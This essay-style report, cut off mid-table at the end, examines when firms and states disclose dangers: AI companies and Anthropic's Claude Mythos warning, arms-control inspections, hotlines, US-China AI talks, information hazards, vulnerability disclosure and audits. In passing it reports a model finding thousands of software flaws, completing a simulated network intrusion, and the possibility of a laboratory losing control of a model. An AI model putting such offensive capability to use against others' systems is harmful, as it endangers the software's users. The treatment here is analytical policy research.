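Companies react to news of each other's progress. According to Ding, OpenAI reported starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, within days of hearing rumours that someone else had made a breakthrough. But the rumours were about a mathematical result rather than a danger, and starting a project quickly doesn't show that OpenAI took less care over safety.

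In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Their statements fit Fudenberg and Koh's account of firms that would slow down if their rivals did, but they are weak evidence because a firm that intended to keep racing would also benefit from persuading its rivals to stop.

The closest thing to a real test of Ding's model came after Anthropic warned in April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos Preview could find serious software flaws. A week later OpenAI expanded a programme, begun in February, that gives trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. The warning may have prompted the expansion, but the case differs from Ding's model. Anthropic published some of Mythos's test results alongside the warning, so OpenAI didn't have to infer Anthropic's progress from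 the danger. Giving defenders better tools may also reduce risk, whereas the acceleration in Ding's model increases it.

Altman called Anthropic's presentation "fear-based marketing". If he was right, Anthropic gained something from the warning besides a lower risk of accidents, and Ding's guarantee doesn't apply. Public records don't show whether the warning made OpenAI hurry, because they don't allow a comparison between what the company did after April and its earlier training and release schedules.

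## How do hostile states exchange safety information?

In June 1950 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, who had advised the wartime atomic bomb project, asked governments to create what he called an open world. Bohr (1950) argued in *Open Letter to the United Nations* that fear of being left behind had driven countries to explore atomic weapons in secret. He thought countries would have no reason for that fear if each could see the others' science, industry and military preparations.

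### Bohr's offer and the reply to it

In 1944, before anyone had a working bomb, Bohr urged President Roosevelt to have the wartime allies discuss joint control. He warned that any temporary lead "may be outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". A month later, Roosevelt and Churchill decided to keep the project secret. Spies were already passing its details to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

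In Bohr's plan, the country with the lead would offer openness first, because it had the most valuable information to give. He thought the offer would help even if a rival refused it, since refusing would look like a confession of weakness. His reasoning is close to Grossman's argument about the unlabelled box of apples.

The standard argument for secrecy is that it protects the weaker side. By later estimates, the United States had about 300 atomic bombs in 1950 and the Soviet Union had about five. If the Soviet Union had been open about its arsenal, American planners would have learned how few bombs it had and where they were. A government in that position has a good reason to keep its arsenal secret even if it plans no attack.

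President Eisenhower tried a limited version of Bohr's offer in 1955, proposing that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military sites and photograph each other's territory from the air. Khrushchev refused, calling it spying. Two years later he alarmed American planners by boasting about Soviet missiles, which he could hardly have done if American planes had been photographing Soviet territory. Bohr was right that secrecy increases fear. Bohr also saw that countries would open up only if something else guaranteed their security, but nobody could provide that guarantee.

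### Why a little inspection may be too little and too much

The political scientists Coe and Vaynman turned the reply to Bohr into a general theory in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019). Arms races are expensive for both sides, and people usually explain them by the fear that a rival would cheat on any agreement. Coe and Vaynman ask why states so rarely end that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere at any time.

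One argument is that an inspector looking for banned missiles also sees the base's weak points. Inspections must reveal enough to make cheating too risky, but not so much that the inspecting state would do better to attack. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

In an example of the model with invented numbers, state A watches state B, which could arm in secret. The two states have 200 to share if they stay at peace. If they fight, A expects 120, B expects 60, and the fighting destroys the other 20. Once B has its new weapon, it can expect 140.

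In each round, a secret programme costs B 2 and has a one-in-five chance of success. The most an agreement can add to what B would get by fighting is the 20 that peace saves. B loses this reward if the programme succeeds, because everyone then knows about the weapon, or if it fails and A detects it. Let λ be the chance of success and τ the chance that A detects a failed attempt. Leaving out a small discount for future payoffs, B keeps its word if

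[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × 20 ≥ λ × (140 − 60) − 2

The right-hand side, B's temptation to cheat, is 14. If A has only satellites and they detect 40 percent of failed attempts, the left-hand side is only 10.4, so B cheats. To deter B, A would have to detect about 63 percent of them.

B could let inspectors in to close the gap. Suppose, though, that each extra ten percentage points of detection also teaches A something that would help it in a war, at B's expense. A will then attack unless the agreement gives it at least as much as an attack would. B has an alternative too. It can expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth

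(0.2 × 140) + (0.8 × 60) − 2 = 74

That leaves at most 126 for A. If the inspectors' knowledge would let A gain more than 126 by attacking, no division of the 200 can satisfy both sides.

| What A gains in a war from each extra ten points of detection | Detection needed to deter B | Most detection B can safely allow | Is a deal possible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 100% | Yes |
| 1 | 66% | 100% | Yes |
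| 3 | 76% | 60% | No |

The detection A needs rises because B gets a smaller share of the peace, and so has less to lose by cheating.

Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is cheating, however tempting it is to cheat and however slowly the other side could respond. Distrust alone therefore can't explain an arms race in their model, where the obstacle is the other information that inspectors pick up.

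### Palaces, battleships and missile factories

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure Iraq gave up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Iraq had suspended its programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspections. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on work by Gregory Koblentz, point out that the office responsible for hiding the programmes also guarded Saddam Hussein. He lived in palaces that were large enough to hide weapons work.

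Saddam had reason to worry about inspectors, because the United States was trying to overthrow him. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. In captured recordings, Iraqi officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. American officials mostly took Iraq's obstruction of inspections as evidence of hidden weapons. This was Milgrom's "extreme skepticism", and it misled them because Iraq had another reason for secrecy.

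Coe and Vaynman conclude that, without this trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. That is too confident, because better information might not have stopped the war. Inspectors returned in November 2002 and even entered palaces, and they had found no stockpiles of banned weapons when the United States invaded four months later.

Between the world wars, the same governments succeeded in limiting some weapons and failed with others, which makes for a cleaner comparison. Treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 limited large warships without inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so spies or newspapers would notice it. But a civilian aircraft factory could switch to making bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly, so limits on air and land forces needed inspectors.

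Britain refused to accept them. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that its stocks of war material had in some respects fallen to "a dangerously low level", which was tolerable only while other countries didn't know. British ministers also wanted to hide this weakness from France, because they feared France would stop believing in Britain's promise to defend it against Germany.

The Cold War provides the best evidence that negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off between transparency and security. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles. American officials then realised they couldn't accept their own proposal, because Soviet inspectors would see stealth technology and other secrets. The Americans later devised a sensor for a missile factory's exit that could detect banned missiles without revealing the design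 of permitted ones. Soviet leaders concluded that their generals were resisting inspections mainly to hide incompetence. The two countries signed the treaty in 1987.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, but the arms races in them account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. It is harder to be sure that the trade-off was decisive each time. For example, they argue that talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 and succeeded in 1972 because satellites had improved. But the missiles had also become easier to recognise. In 1964 the Soviet Union used the same rockets and launch sites for warheads and spacecraft, while by the 1970s it kept most of its long-range missiles in underground silos.

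### When the technology is everywhere

The trade-off between verifying an agreement and protecting secrets can be worse for technologies that civilians also use. If the military and civilian versions look alike, inspectors need a closer look to tell them apart. If armies and companies use the technology for many purposes, that closer look exposes more secrets unrelated to the agreement.

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and photographs of the outside aren't enough to show which it is doing. But nuclear plants are mostly separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector inside one learns little about a country's tanks or aircraft. This helps explain why most countries without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the IAEA.

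Space technology acquired both problems as it developed. In 1967, countries banned nuclear weapons in orbit without inspections because satellites were few and had narrow purposes. By the late 1970s, militaries used satellites for navigation and targeting, and businesses relied on them too. A spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it. Soviet negotiators wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle. The United States refused and couldn't find an acceptable way to prove that the shuttle was harmless. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

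AI is likely to be at least as difficult. A model that plans deliveries may also be able to plan air strikes, and inspectors who examined it closely enough to rule this out could learn much of what makes it valuable. Rivals may find it easier to agree on how to behave, or on what to tell each other when something goes wrong, than on what each may build.

### Messages that cost little to send

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, an important message from Khrushchev took nearly 12 hours to reach President Kennedy in readable form. The two governments set up a direct line the following year. The line, nicknamed the "red telephone", connected teleprinters so that each side could write and translate messages without rushing.

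Leaders could choose what to reveal over the hotline between Washington and Moscow. On 8 June 1967, during a war between Israel and its neighbours, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, and American planes took off from a nearby aircraft carrier to help. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why. Soviet forces might have seen the planes anyway, but they couldn't have known what the planes were for. Johnson's message removed that reason to panic without revealing a military secret.

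A hotline helps only if the other side answers. After an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a request from the US defence secretary to speak by phone.

The navies needed a more routine arrangement. American and Soviet warships often harassed each other, and in May 1967 the destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet ships on two successive days. A 1972 agreement required captains to keep a safe distance and not to simulate attacks by aiming weapons at the other side's ships. The navies also agreed to give a few days' notice of dangerous exercises, exchange information about collisions, and meet every year to review complaints. They gave up little secrecy, because ships on the surface are visible and the agreement didn't require either navy to reveal its plans or where its submarines were.

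Serious incidents became less common, though relations between the countries were also improving. The agreement didn't resolve disputes about where ships had the right to sail. In 1988 Soviet vessels deliberately bumped two American warships in Black Sea waters that the Soviet Union claimed.

Later that year the two countries agreed to announce every test of a long-range ballistic missile at least 24 hours ahead. The notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the missile should land. For a missile fired from a submarine, it gives the launch area only as a general area of sea. Satellites would detect the launch almost at once, so the notice reveals very little to an enemy, but it lets the people monitoring launches know that the missile is a test and not an attack.

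### The notice that didn't arrive

On 25 January 1995 scientists launched a research rocket from Norway to study the northern lights. Norway had informed Russia weeks earlier, but the notice never reached the crew of the Russian early-warning radar that spotted the rocket. At first it looked like a missile from an American submarine, and the alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. The rocket flew away from Russia and came down near the island of Spitsbergen.

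Specialists disagree about how close Russia came to a mistake. Norway had given the right government an accurate warning in good time, but the warning didn't get from the Russian officials who received it to the soldiers who needed it. The 1988 agreement wouldn't have helped, because it covered American and Soviet missiles, not Norwegian research rockets.

In 2000 the United States and Russia agreed to build a centre in Moscow where officers from both countries would look at early-warning data together. The centre could have dealt with this kind of failure, but it never opened.

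### What New START revealed, and what ended in 2026

The New START treaty, in force from 2011, went much further. It limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each and required them to exchange detailed lists of their missiles, launchers and bombers twice a year. Every missile and bomber had its own identification number. The countries also had to notify each other when they moved or scrapped a missile or bomber, and by early 2023 they had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications.

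Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. At a missile base, the hosts told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts first covered the warheads so that the inspectors could count them without seeing their design. Like the sensor at the missile factory, the covers hid details that would help an enemy but still let the inspectors check what they needed to.

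Most of these exchanges had stopped long before New START expired on 5 February 2026. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, during its war in Ukraine, and the United States then withheld its data too. The expiry ended the treaty's binding limits and removed the legal basis for restarting the exchanges.

Countries can still use satellites to count each other's silos, submarines and bombers, but not the warheads inside each missile. If a country has 100 missiles that can each carry up to ten warheads, it might have deployed anywhere from 100 to 1,000. A cautious rival would plan for the larger number, as the Americans did when they couldn't check Khrushchev's boasts.

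No successor treaty was ready when New START expired. In September 2025 President Putin had offered to keep to its limits for another year, but this would not have preserved the treaty's means of verifying them. President Trump called for a new treaty instead of an extension. On the day of expiry, the two countries agreed to resume high-level military talks, which had been suspended since 2021. The hotline and the launch notices required by the 1988 agreement could continue without New START. They let each side know that a particular launch is a test, but don't reveal the size of the other's arsenal.

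### The United States and China on AI

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. In September 2026, at the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents.

The commitments are in writing, though in two separate texts. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI", with the next exchange in November, and an agreement to establish the channel. The White House version is almost the same but calls the technology "super intelligence". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints it beside an identical copy of the Chinese statement. China's text uses "AI", although the White House said both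 sides had agreed to use "super intelligence", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026).

The missing definition of an incident matters more than the name. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Huxiu's Chinese commentary *中美AI具体谈了什么？* ("What Exactly Did China and the US Discuss on AI?", 2026) described the channel as still only a concept. It reported that the two countries had not settled who decides whether something is a serious threat to national security, or whether one side could set the threshold alone.

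Trump and Xi's talks in Shenzhen on 19 November produced less in writing. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability". Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

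The best-known result of the November meeting rests on one official's account. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC the next day that Trump and Xi had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how this would work. In 2024, President Biden and Xi made a narrower pledge to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included it in their published accounts.

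The incident channel most resembles the 1963 hotline, since it would let the two governments talk without obliging them to say anything. The dialogue could become something like the yearly meetings between the American and Soviet navies, if it continues when relations are bad. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, argue that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before a crisis forces them to use the channel. The Chinese text also contains a promise of a memorandum on crisis communication between the two armed forces "as soon as possible", which may be closer to the 1972 agreement. The announcements include nothing like New START's lists or inspections.

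Copying the 1988 launch notices for AI incidents would be difficult. A missile launch is easy to define, and a country reveals little by announcing one because its rival will see it anyway. But if a Chinese or American laboratory briefly loses control of a model, the other country may never find out. Reporting the failure could also reveal how advanced the laboratory is, as in Ding's model of safety warnings. Governments may therefore use the channel mainly for incidents that their rivals can already see.

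Huxiu relays a CNN report that an AI error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese cargo ship in the Middle East in spring 2026, during the conflict with Iran. An American military analyst had used a chatbot to assess the ship, and the chatbot falsely reported that it was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off and special forces were preparing to board when a senior analyst reread the report and found it baseless. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it wasn't aware of the episode.

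CNN published the story on 18 September, two days before negotiators met to prepare the summit. Huxiu suspects a connection, but neither government has confirmed one. If the boarding had gone ahead, a quick message admitting the mistake might have calmed Beijing, as Johnson's message was meant to calm Moscow in 1967. Bessent was leading the work for the United States, but China had not yet made clear who would answer, according to Huxiu.

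## When does disclosure itself increase the danger?

An exact account of how a gas tank could burst helps the engineer who has to keep it intact, but it also helps anyone who wants to burst it. Bostrom's *Information Hazards* (2011) introduced the usual term for this problem, defining an information hazard as a risk that comes from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone to cause it.

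Disclosure most obviously increases the danger when it provides instructions, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly germ or the blueprint of a bomb. Bostrom calls these data hazards. An idea hazard doesn't require such detail, because a skilled person who learns that something is possible may be able to work out the rest. After August 1945, every government knew that an atomic bomb would work, so people on later bomb projects didn't have to wonder, as those on the first had. An attention hazard shows people where to look. Someone who wants to do harm has many options and doesn't know which is best, so an expert's list of society's worst weaknesses saves them the search, even if every item is already public.

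Secrecy can backfire too. Bostrom notes that an adversary who notices a clumsy attempt to hide an idea may conclude that it is valuable. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. Bostrom classifies the ways information can do harm but deliberately doesn't weigh them against the benefits, so his paper doesn't show whether an idea should be published.

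### The bird flu papers

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. H5N1 rarely infects humans, but about 60 percent of those known to have caught it had died. The experiments suggested that the virus could one day cause a pandemic. The teams submitted their papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

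The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) for advice. In December 2011 the board unanimously recommended that the journals print the conclusions but omit the details needed to repeat the work. It had never made such a recommendation before. In a statement reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), its members explained that the details could help "some person, organization, or government" to make a similar virus. Butler and Ledford's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* reports that they also feared more laboratories would take up the research and one of them would let the virus escape. In Bostrom's terms, the board accepted the idea hazard, because the world needed to know what H5N1 could become, and tried to withhold only the data.

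Holding back the data proved impractical. Health officials in countries with H5N1 could use the details to check whether the virus was changing in dangerous ways, so the journals would consider cuts only if people who needed the full versions could get them another way. The US government looked for a secure way to share them but didn't find one. In February 2012, WHO brought together 22 people, including the researchers and representatives of affected countries. They concluded that nobody could set up such a channel in time, and some pointed out that a competent scientist could fill in the gaps because the methods were well known.

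In March the board read revised versions of the papers and changed its mind. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's in full, and by 12 votes to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some changes. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the majority's reasons. The revised papers clarified the results and no longer seemed to describe a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The details might help officials to spot dangerous strains in animals. Withholding them could also damage cooperation with other countries, which had supplied the original virus samples.

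The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper would allow misuse in the near future. They also doubted that anyone could put the details to good use soon, because existing surveillance couldn't detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it had spread. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, later complained that officials had designed the meeting's agenda to produce a vote for publication.

Both papers appeared within three months. No misuse is known, but this doesn't show that the majority was right. Even if publication had carried a 1% risk of a deliberate pandemic, there would still have been a 99% chance of not seeing one.

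### Worst cases at chemical plants

People who live near a chemical plant have a stronger claim to dangerous information than readers of a scientific journal, because they may die if the plant fails. Under a 1990 US law, about 15,000 plants had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a safety plan by June 1999. Each plan included a worst-case scenario estimating how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people lived within that distance.

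The EPA originally planned to put its entire database of chemical plants on the internet. The FBI and the chemical industry objected that a terrorist could search it for the plant where an attack would kill the most people. Anyone can see a large tank from the road, so the fear was mainly of an attention hazard, meaning that the database would draw attackers to targets that were already visible.

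In August 1999 Congress blocked freedom of information requests for the scenarios while the government studied the risk. Rules issued in 2000 created at least 50 reading rooms nationwide. Visitors had to show identification and could take notes but not make copies. They could read the scenarios for plants that threatened the area where they lived or worked, and for up to ten plants a month anywhere else.

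These limits let a neighbour learn about one plant but hinder an attacker, who would want to compare thousands. At ten a month, one person would need 125 years to read all 15,000 scenarios.

The neighbours still lost a good deal, because a resident might have to drive for hours to reach a reading room and would go only if they already suspected a problem. Fung and his co-authors expect this kind of disclosure to fail because it isn't part of anything people already do. Companies had to summarise their scenarios at a public meeting and could publish them in full, but few had much reason to publicise how many people could die.

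Environmental groups also argued that secrecy didn't stop tanks from bursting by accident, and that publicity might push companies towards safer chemicals. Companies that remove the hazard no longer need to keep it secret. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Washington's main sewage works replaced its chlorine gas with a form of bleach that can't drift across a city in a cloud, so its old worst-case scenario was no longer useful to an attacker. But many plants can't change their processes that fast. If public pressure takes years to work, attackers can use the list in the meantime.

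### Warning the software maker first

Software makers can often fix a security flaw within weeks. A researcher who finds one could tell only the maker, which might ignore it, or could publish at once and alert attackers as well as users. Most researchers now use a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which they warn the maker privately and publish after a deadline. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the company's own search for flaws, the convention is to publish after 90 days. If the maker releases a patch (a repair for users to install) before then, researchers publish about 45 days after its release.

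The deadline is there because the maker has too little reason to hurry when an attack would mostly hurt its customers. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), by Ashish Arora, Ramayya Krishnan and colleagues, found that once a flaw was public, the software's maker was nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. But an earlier study by Arora, Anand Nandkumar and Rahul Telang found that attacks on a secret flaw jumped when the maker patched it. A patch also discloses the flaw, because attackers can study what it repairs and go after users who haven't installed it.

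Suppose a maker under no pressure takes 12 weeks on average to fix a flaw, and publication cuts this to 4.8 weeks, in line with Arora's estimate. The table shows the average number of weeks that attackers know about a flaw before the maker fixes it. The last row assumes that a deadline speeds up the maker as much as publication does.

| What the researcher does | If attackers already know 1 flaw in 10 | If they already know 1 in 2 |
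|---|---|---|
| Tells only the maker | 1.2 weeks | 6.0 weeks |
| Publishes at once | 4.8 weeks | 4.8 weeks |
| Tells the maker and publishes after 90 days | 0.8 weeks | 2.6 weeks |

Publishing at once is better than telling only the maker if attackers already know more than 40 percent of flaws. The 90-day deadline is better than either, because the maker hurries while most attackers don't yet know about the flaw. But if the maker takes 12 weeks on average with or without a deadline, the deadline raises the exposure in the first column from 1.2 weeks to 4.9.

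### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's warning in April 2026 strained this system because its model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find flaws much faster than people could fix them. The announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software.

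Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that they couldn't responsibly describe more than 99 percent of the flaws because those had no patch yet. They conceded that this made some of their claims hard to verify. For some of these flaws, they published a hash, a short code computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document's contents, but once Anthropic publishes the document, anyone can check that it matches.

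Anthropic's warning was itself an idea hazard because it revealed to attackers what an AI model could now do, and it may also have led rivals to speed up. Anthropic argued that other developers would soon have similar models anyway, so a head start helped defenders more than the news helped attackers. On the day of the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) agreed with the restriction in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

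Sam Altman, who called the warning marketing, is a competitor, but some independent experts were suspicious too. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Schneier's main complaint was that Anthropic asked for trust while refusing to release details.

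The best outside evidence comes from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tested the model. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected one. The test also doesn't settle Schneier's point about finding unknown flaws in real software. But it does show that the warning had a factual basis, regardless of its effect on Anthropic's reputation.

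Defenders have been slow to use their head start. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws in open-source software, whose code anyone can read, and maintainers had patched 97 of them, according to figures relayed by Coopersmith (2026) in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 reported and 629 patched (Anthropic, 2026). The share patched had risen from 6 to 12 percent, but the number without a known patch had grown from about 1,500 to about 4,500. The true number of repairs is probably higher, because some maintainers fix flaws without announcing it.

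Volunteers maintain much of this software, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly because they needed time to design patches. A deadline does little to hurry people already working as fast as they can. Publishing unpatched flaws in their software on day 90 would mostly help attackers, but waiting indefinitely would remove the pressure on makers that could patch faster.

### Who can act, and how soon?

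All these disputes depend on whether the information helps defenders more than attackers, and how soon defenders can act on it. The US biosecurity board drafted a similar test after the bird flu dispute. NSABB's draft *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research* (2012) proposes asking whether the research creates a virus that could do great harm, whether the harm could come soon, whether vaccines and other defences are lacking, and whether someone with ordinary skills and little extra knowledge could misuse the results. If defences are lacking, it suggests, scientists might delay publication until defences are ready. The board admitted that the answers depend on "informed but subjective judgments", as its own split vote had shown.

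Defences differ greatly in speed. A software company can send a patch to millions of users within days of writing it. A chemical plant may need years to replace a dangerous gas, and no country could vaccinate everyone against a new flu before it spread. Slow defences strengthen the case for withholding details, unless defenders need those details to get started, as the flu researchers argued they did.

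In differential disclosure, the discloser gives less detail to wider audiences. Anthropic sent the full report on each flaw to the people who maintained the software, let about 50 organisations use the model, and gave the public a warning and running totals. It also adds detail to its public ledger over time. Each entry starts with only a hash and a date. Anthropic adds the flaw's severity once the maintainer has the report, and the software's name when the deadline passes. Similarly, Kolt and colleagues propose that AI developers share their training methods only with governments.

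Secrets become harder to keep as more people learn them. If each recipient independently has a 1 percent chance of leaking a report, the chance of a leak is 5 percent with five recipients, 39 percent with 50, and more than 99 percent with 500. Wide sharing is therefore suitable only for information that would do limited harm if it leaked, or that needs to stay secret only briefly. Someone also has to decide who should receive each piece of information and give them a secure way to get it, which nobody managed to do for the bird flu papers.

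Critics of differential disclosure object that it lets disclosers withhold embarrassing information by citing security. An American case illustrates their concern. In 1948 a B-29 bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment, killing nine people. Three of the widows sued, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report on national security grounds. The Supreme Court accepted this claim in 1953 without reading the report. A victim's daughter obtained a copy in 2000. It contained little about the secret equipment but showed that the Air Force had not fitted heat shields meant to prevent engine fires. A court later refused to reopen the case, partly because the report might have seemed sensitive during the Cold War.

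Nobody has shown that Anthropic is hiding anything similar, but outsiders can't easily rule it out. The security company VulnCheck examined the ledger after five months and found many discrepancies. For example, Anthropic had updated it in bulk only twice, so the date beside a flaw was not the day the public could first read about it. Coordinated disclosure has one protection that the Air Force's secrecy lacked, a deadline by which the discloser has to publish. But a deadline is of little use for information that will still be dangerous in 20 years, such as how to make a virus more contagious.

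### When staff stop writing things down

Pressure to disclose can also stop staff from recording a danger. General Motors took more than ten years to recall cars with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine and disable the airbags. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. Anton Valukas, a former prosecutor hired by the company to investigate, found in 2014 that some employees took no notes at safety meetings because they believed the company's lawyers didn't want any. A 2008 training presentation had told staff to avoid words such as "defect" in their reports, and to write "issue" or "matter" instead of "problem".

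The same thing happens after cyberattacks. For *Lessons Lost* (2023), Daniel Woods and colleagues interviewed 69 experts about how companies respond to these attacks. Lawyers often directed the technical investigation, advised the investigators not to write a formal report or list the repairs needed, and restricted access to any documents that existed. They had good reason to worry that such documents could end up with plaintiffs. In 2020 a US judge ordered the bank Capital One to give an outside firm's report on its data breach to customers who were suing it.

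Interviews can't show how many reports went unwritten, and General Motors is a single company with many other failings. But the evidence is consistent with the drop in Danish aviation reports once outsiders could read them. A safe harbour from the regulator doesn't solve the problem, because customers can still sue and newspapers can still print the story.

The usual reply is that good records also protect a firm in court. A dated report showing that staff found and repaired a fault is evidence of care, while missing records can make a jury suspect a cover-up. US federal courts generally don't let a plaintiff use a repair made after an accident to prove the company was negligent.

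Hospitals provide some evidence for this reply. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering compensation when the hospital was at fault. Allen Kachalia and colleagues found in 2010 that new claims had fallen from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters, and lawsuits by about two-thirds. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the policy may not explain the whole drop. Still, disclosure did not lead to the surge in lawsuits that lawyers often predict.

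A written warning can be used against a company in court if the company did nothing about it. After Three Mile Island, the plant's owner sued Babcock & Wilcox, and a memo about the emergency cooling by Bert Dunn, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer, was an important part of the owner's case. A lawyer thinking only of that trial would have wanted Dunn to raise the problem without writing it down, but then his colleagues would have had even less to act on before the accident.

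## How can outsiders tell whether a disclosure is true?

In November 2018, a month after the Lion Air crash, Boeing told the public that the 737 MAX was "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies". According to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, the company had already begun redesigning the plane's MCAS flight-control software because an internal review had found it to be a safety problem. A manufacturer with a safe aircraft would have said the same thing, so passengers learned almost nothing from the statement.

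### When safe and unsafe firms make the same claim

Grossman and Milgrom assumed that firms could stay silent but not lie. If firms can lie, a claim of safety is evidence of safety only if safe firms make it more often than unsafe ones.

Suppose 100 chemical plants store a toxic gas, and 20 of them have unsafe tanks. If all 100 announce that their tanks are safe, a neighbour of any one plant still faces a 20 percent chance that its tanks are unsafe. If something stops 15 of the 20 unsafe plants from making the claim, only 5 of the 85 plants that make it are unsafe, and the chance for a neighbour of one of those 85 falls to about 6 percent.

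A large enough penalty for lying can deter a firm with a bad product from claiming it is good. If a lie is worth $50 million and has a one-in-ten chance of coming out, the penalty has to exceed $500 million to deter it. Evidence that others can test also helps outsiders tell good products from bad, because a firm with a bad product would rather not hand it over. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own simulated attack with Claude Mythos Preview, so it didn't have to rely on Anthropic's account of what the model could do. Inspectors with access can also look for problems that the firm never mentioned. Lies are more likely to come out when employees are free to contradict their employer, and this makes every penalty more effective.

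Many governments rely on private inspectors, and the firm under inspection usually hires them.

### The auditors of Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state regulator. The rules were strict on paper. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for filing a false report.

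But each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found that factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

Together with the regulator, the researchers ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half the plants kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed several things at once:

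- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the measurements without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 93 percent of plants met the limit for soot and dust from their boilers. When the colleges measured the same boilers, 59 percent of the readings were over the limit. The auditors had reported a suspicious number of readings just below the limit, at 75 to 100 percent of it.

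| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings just below the limit | Colleges' readings just below the limit |
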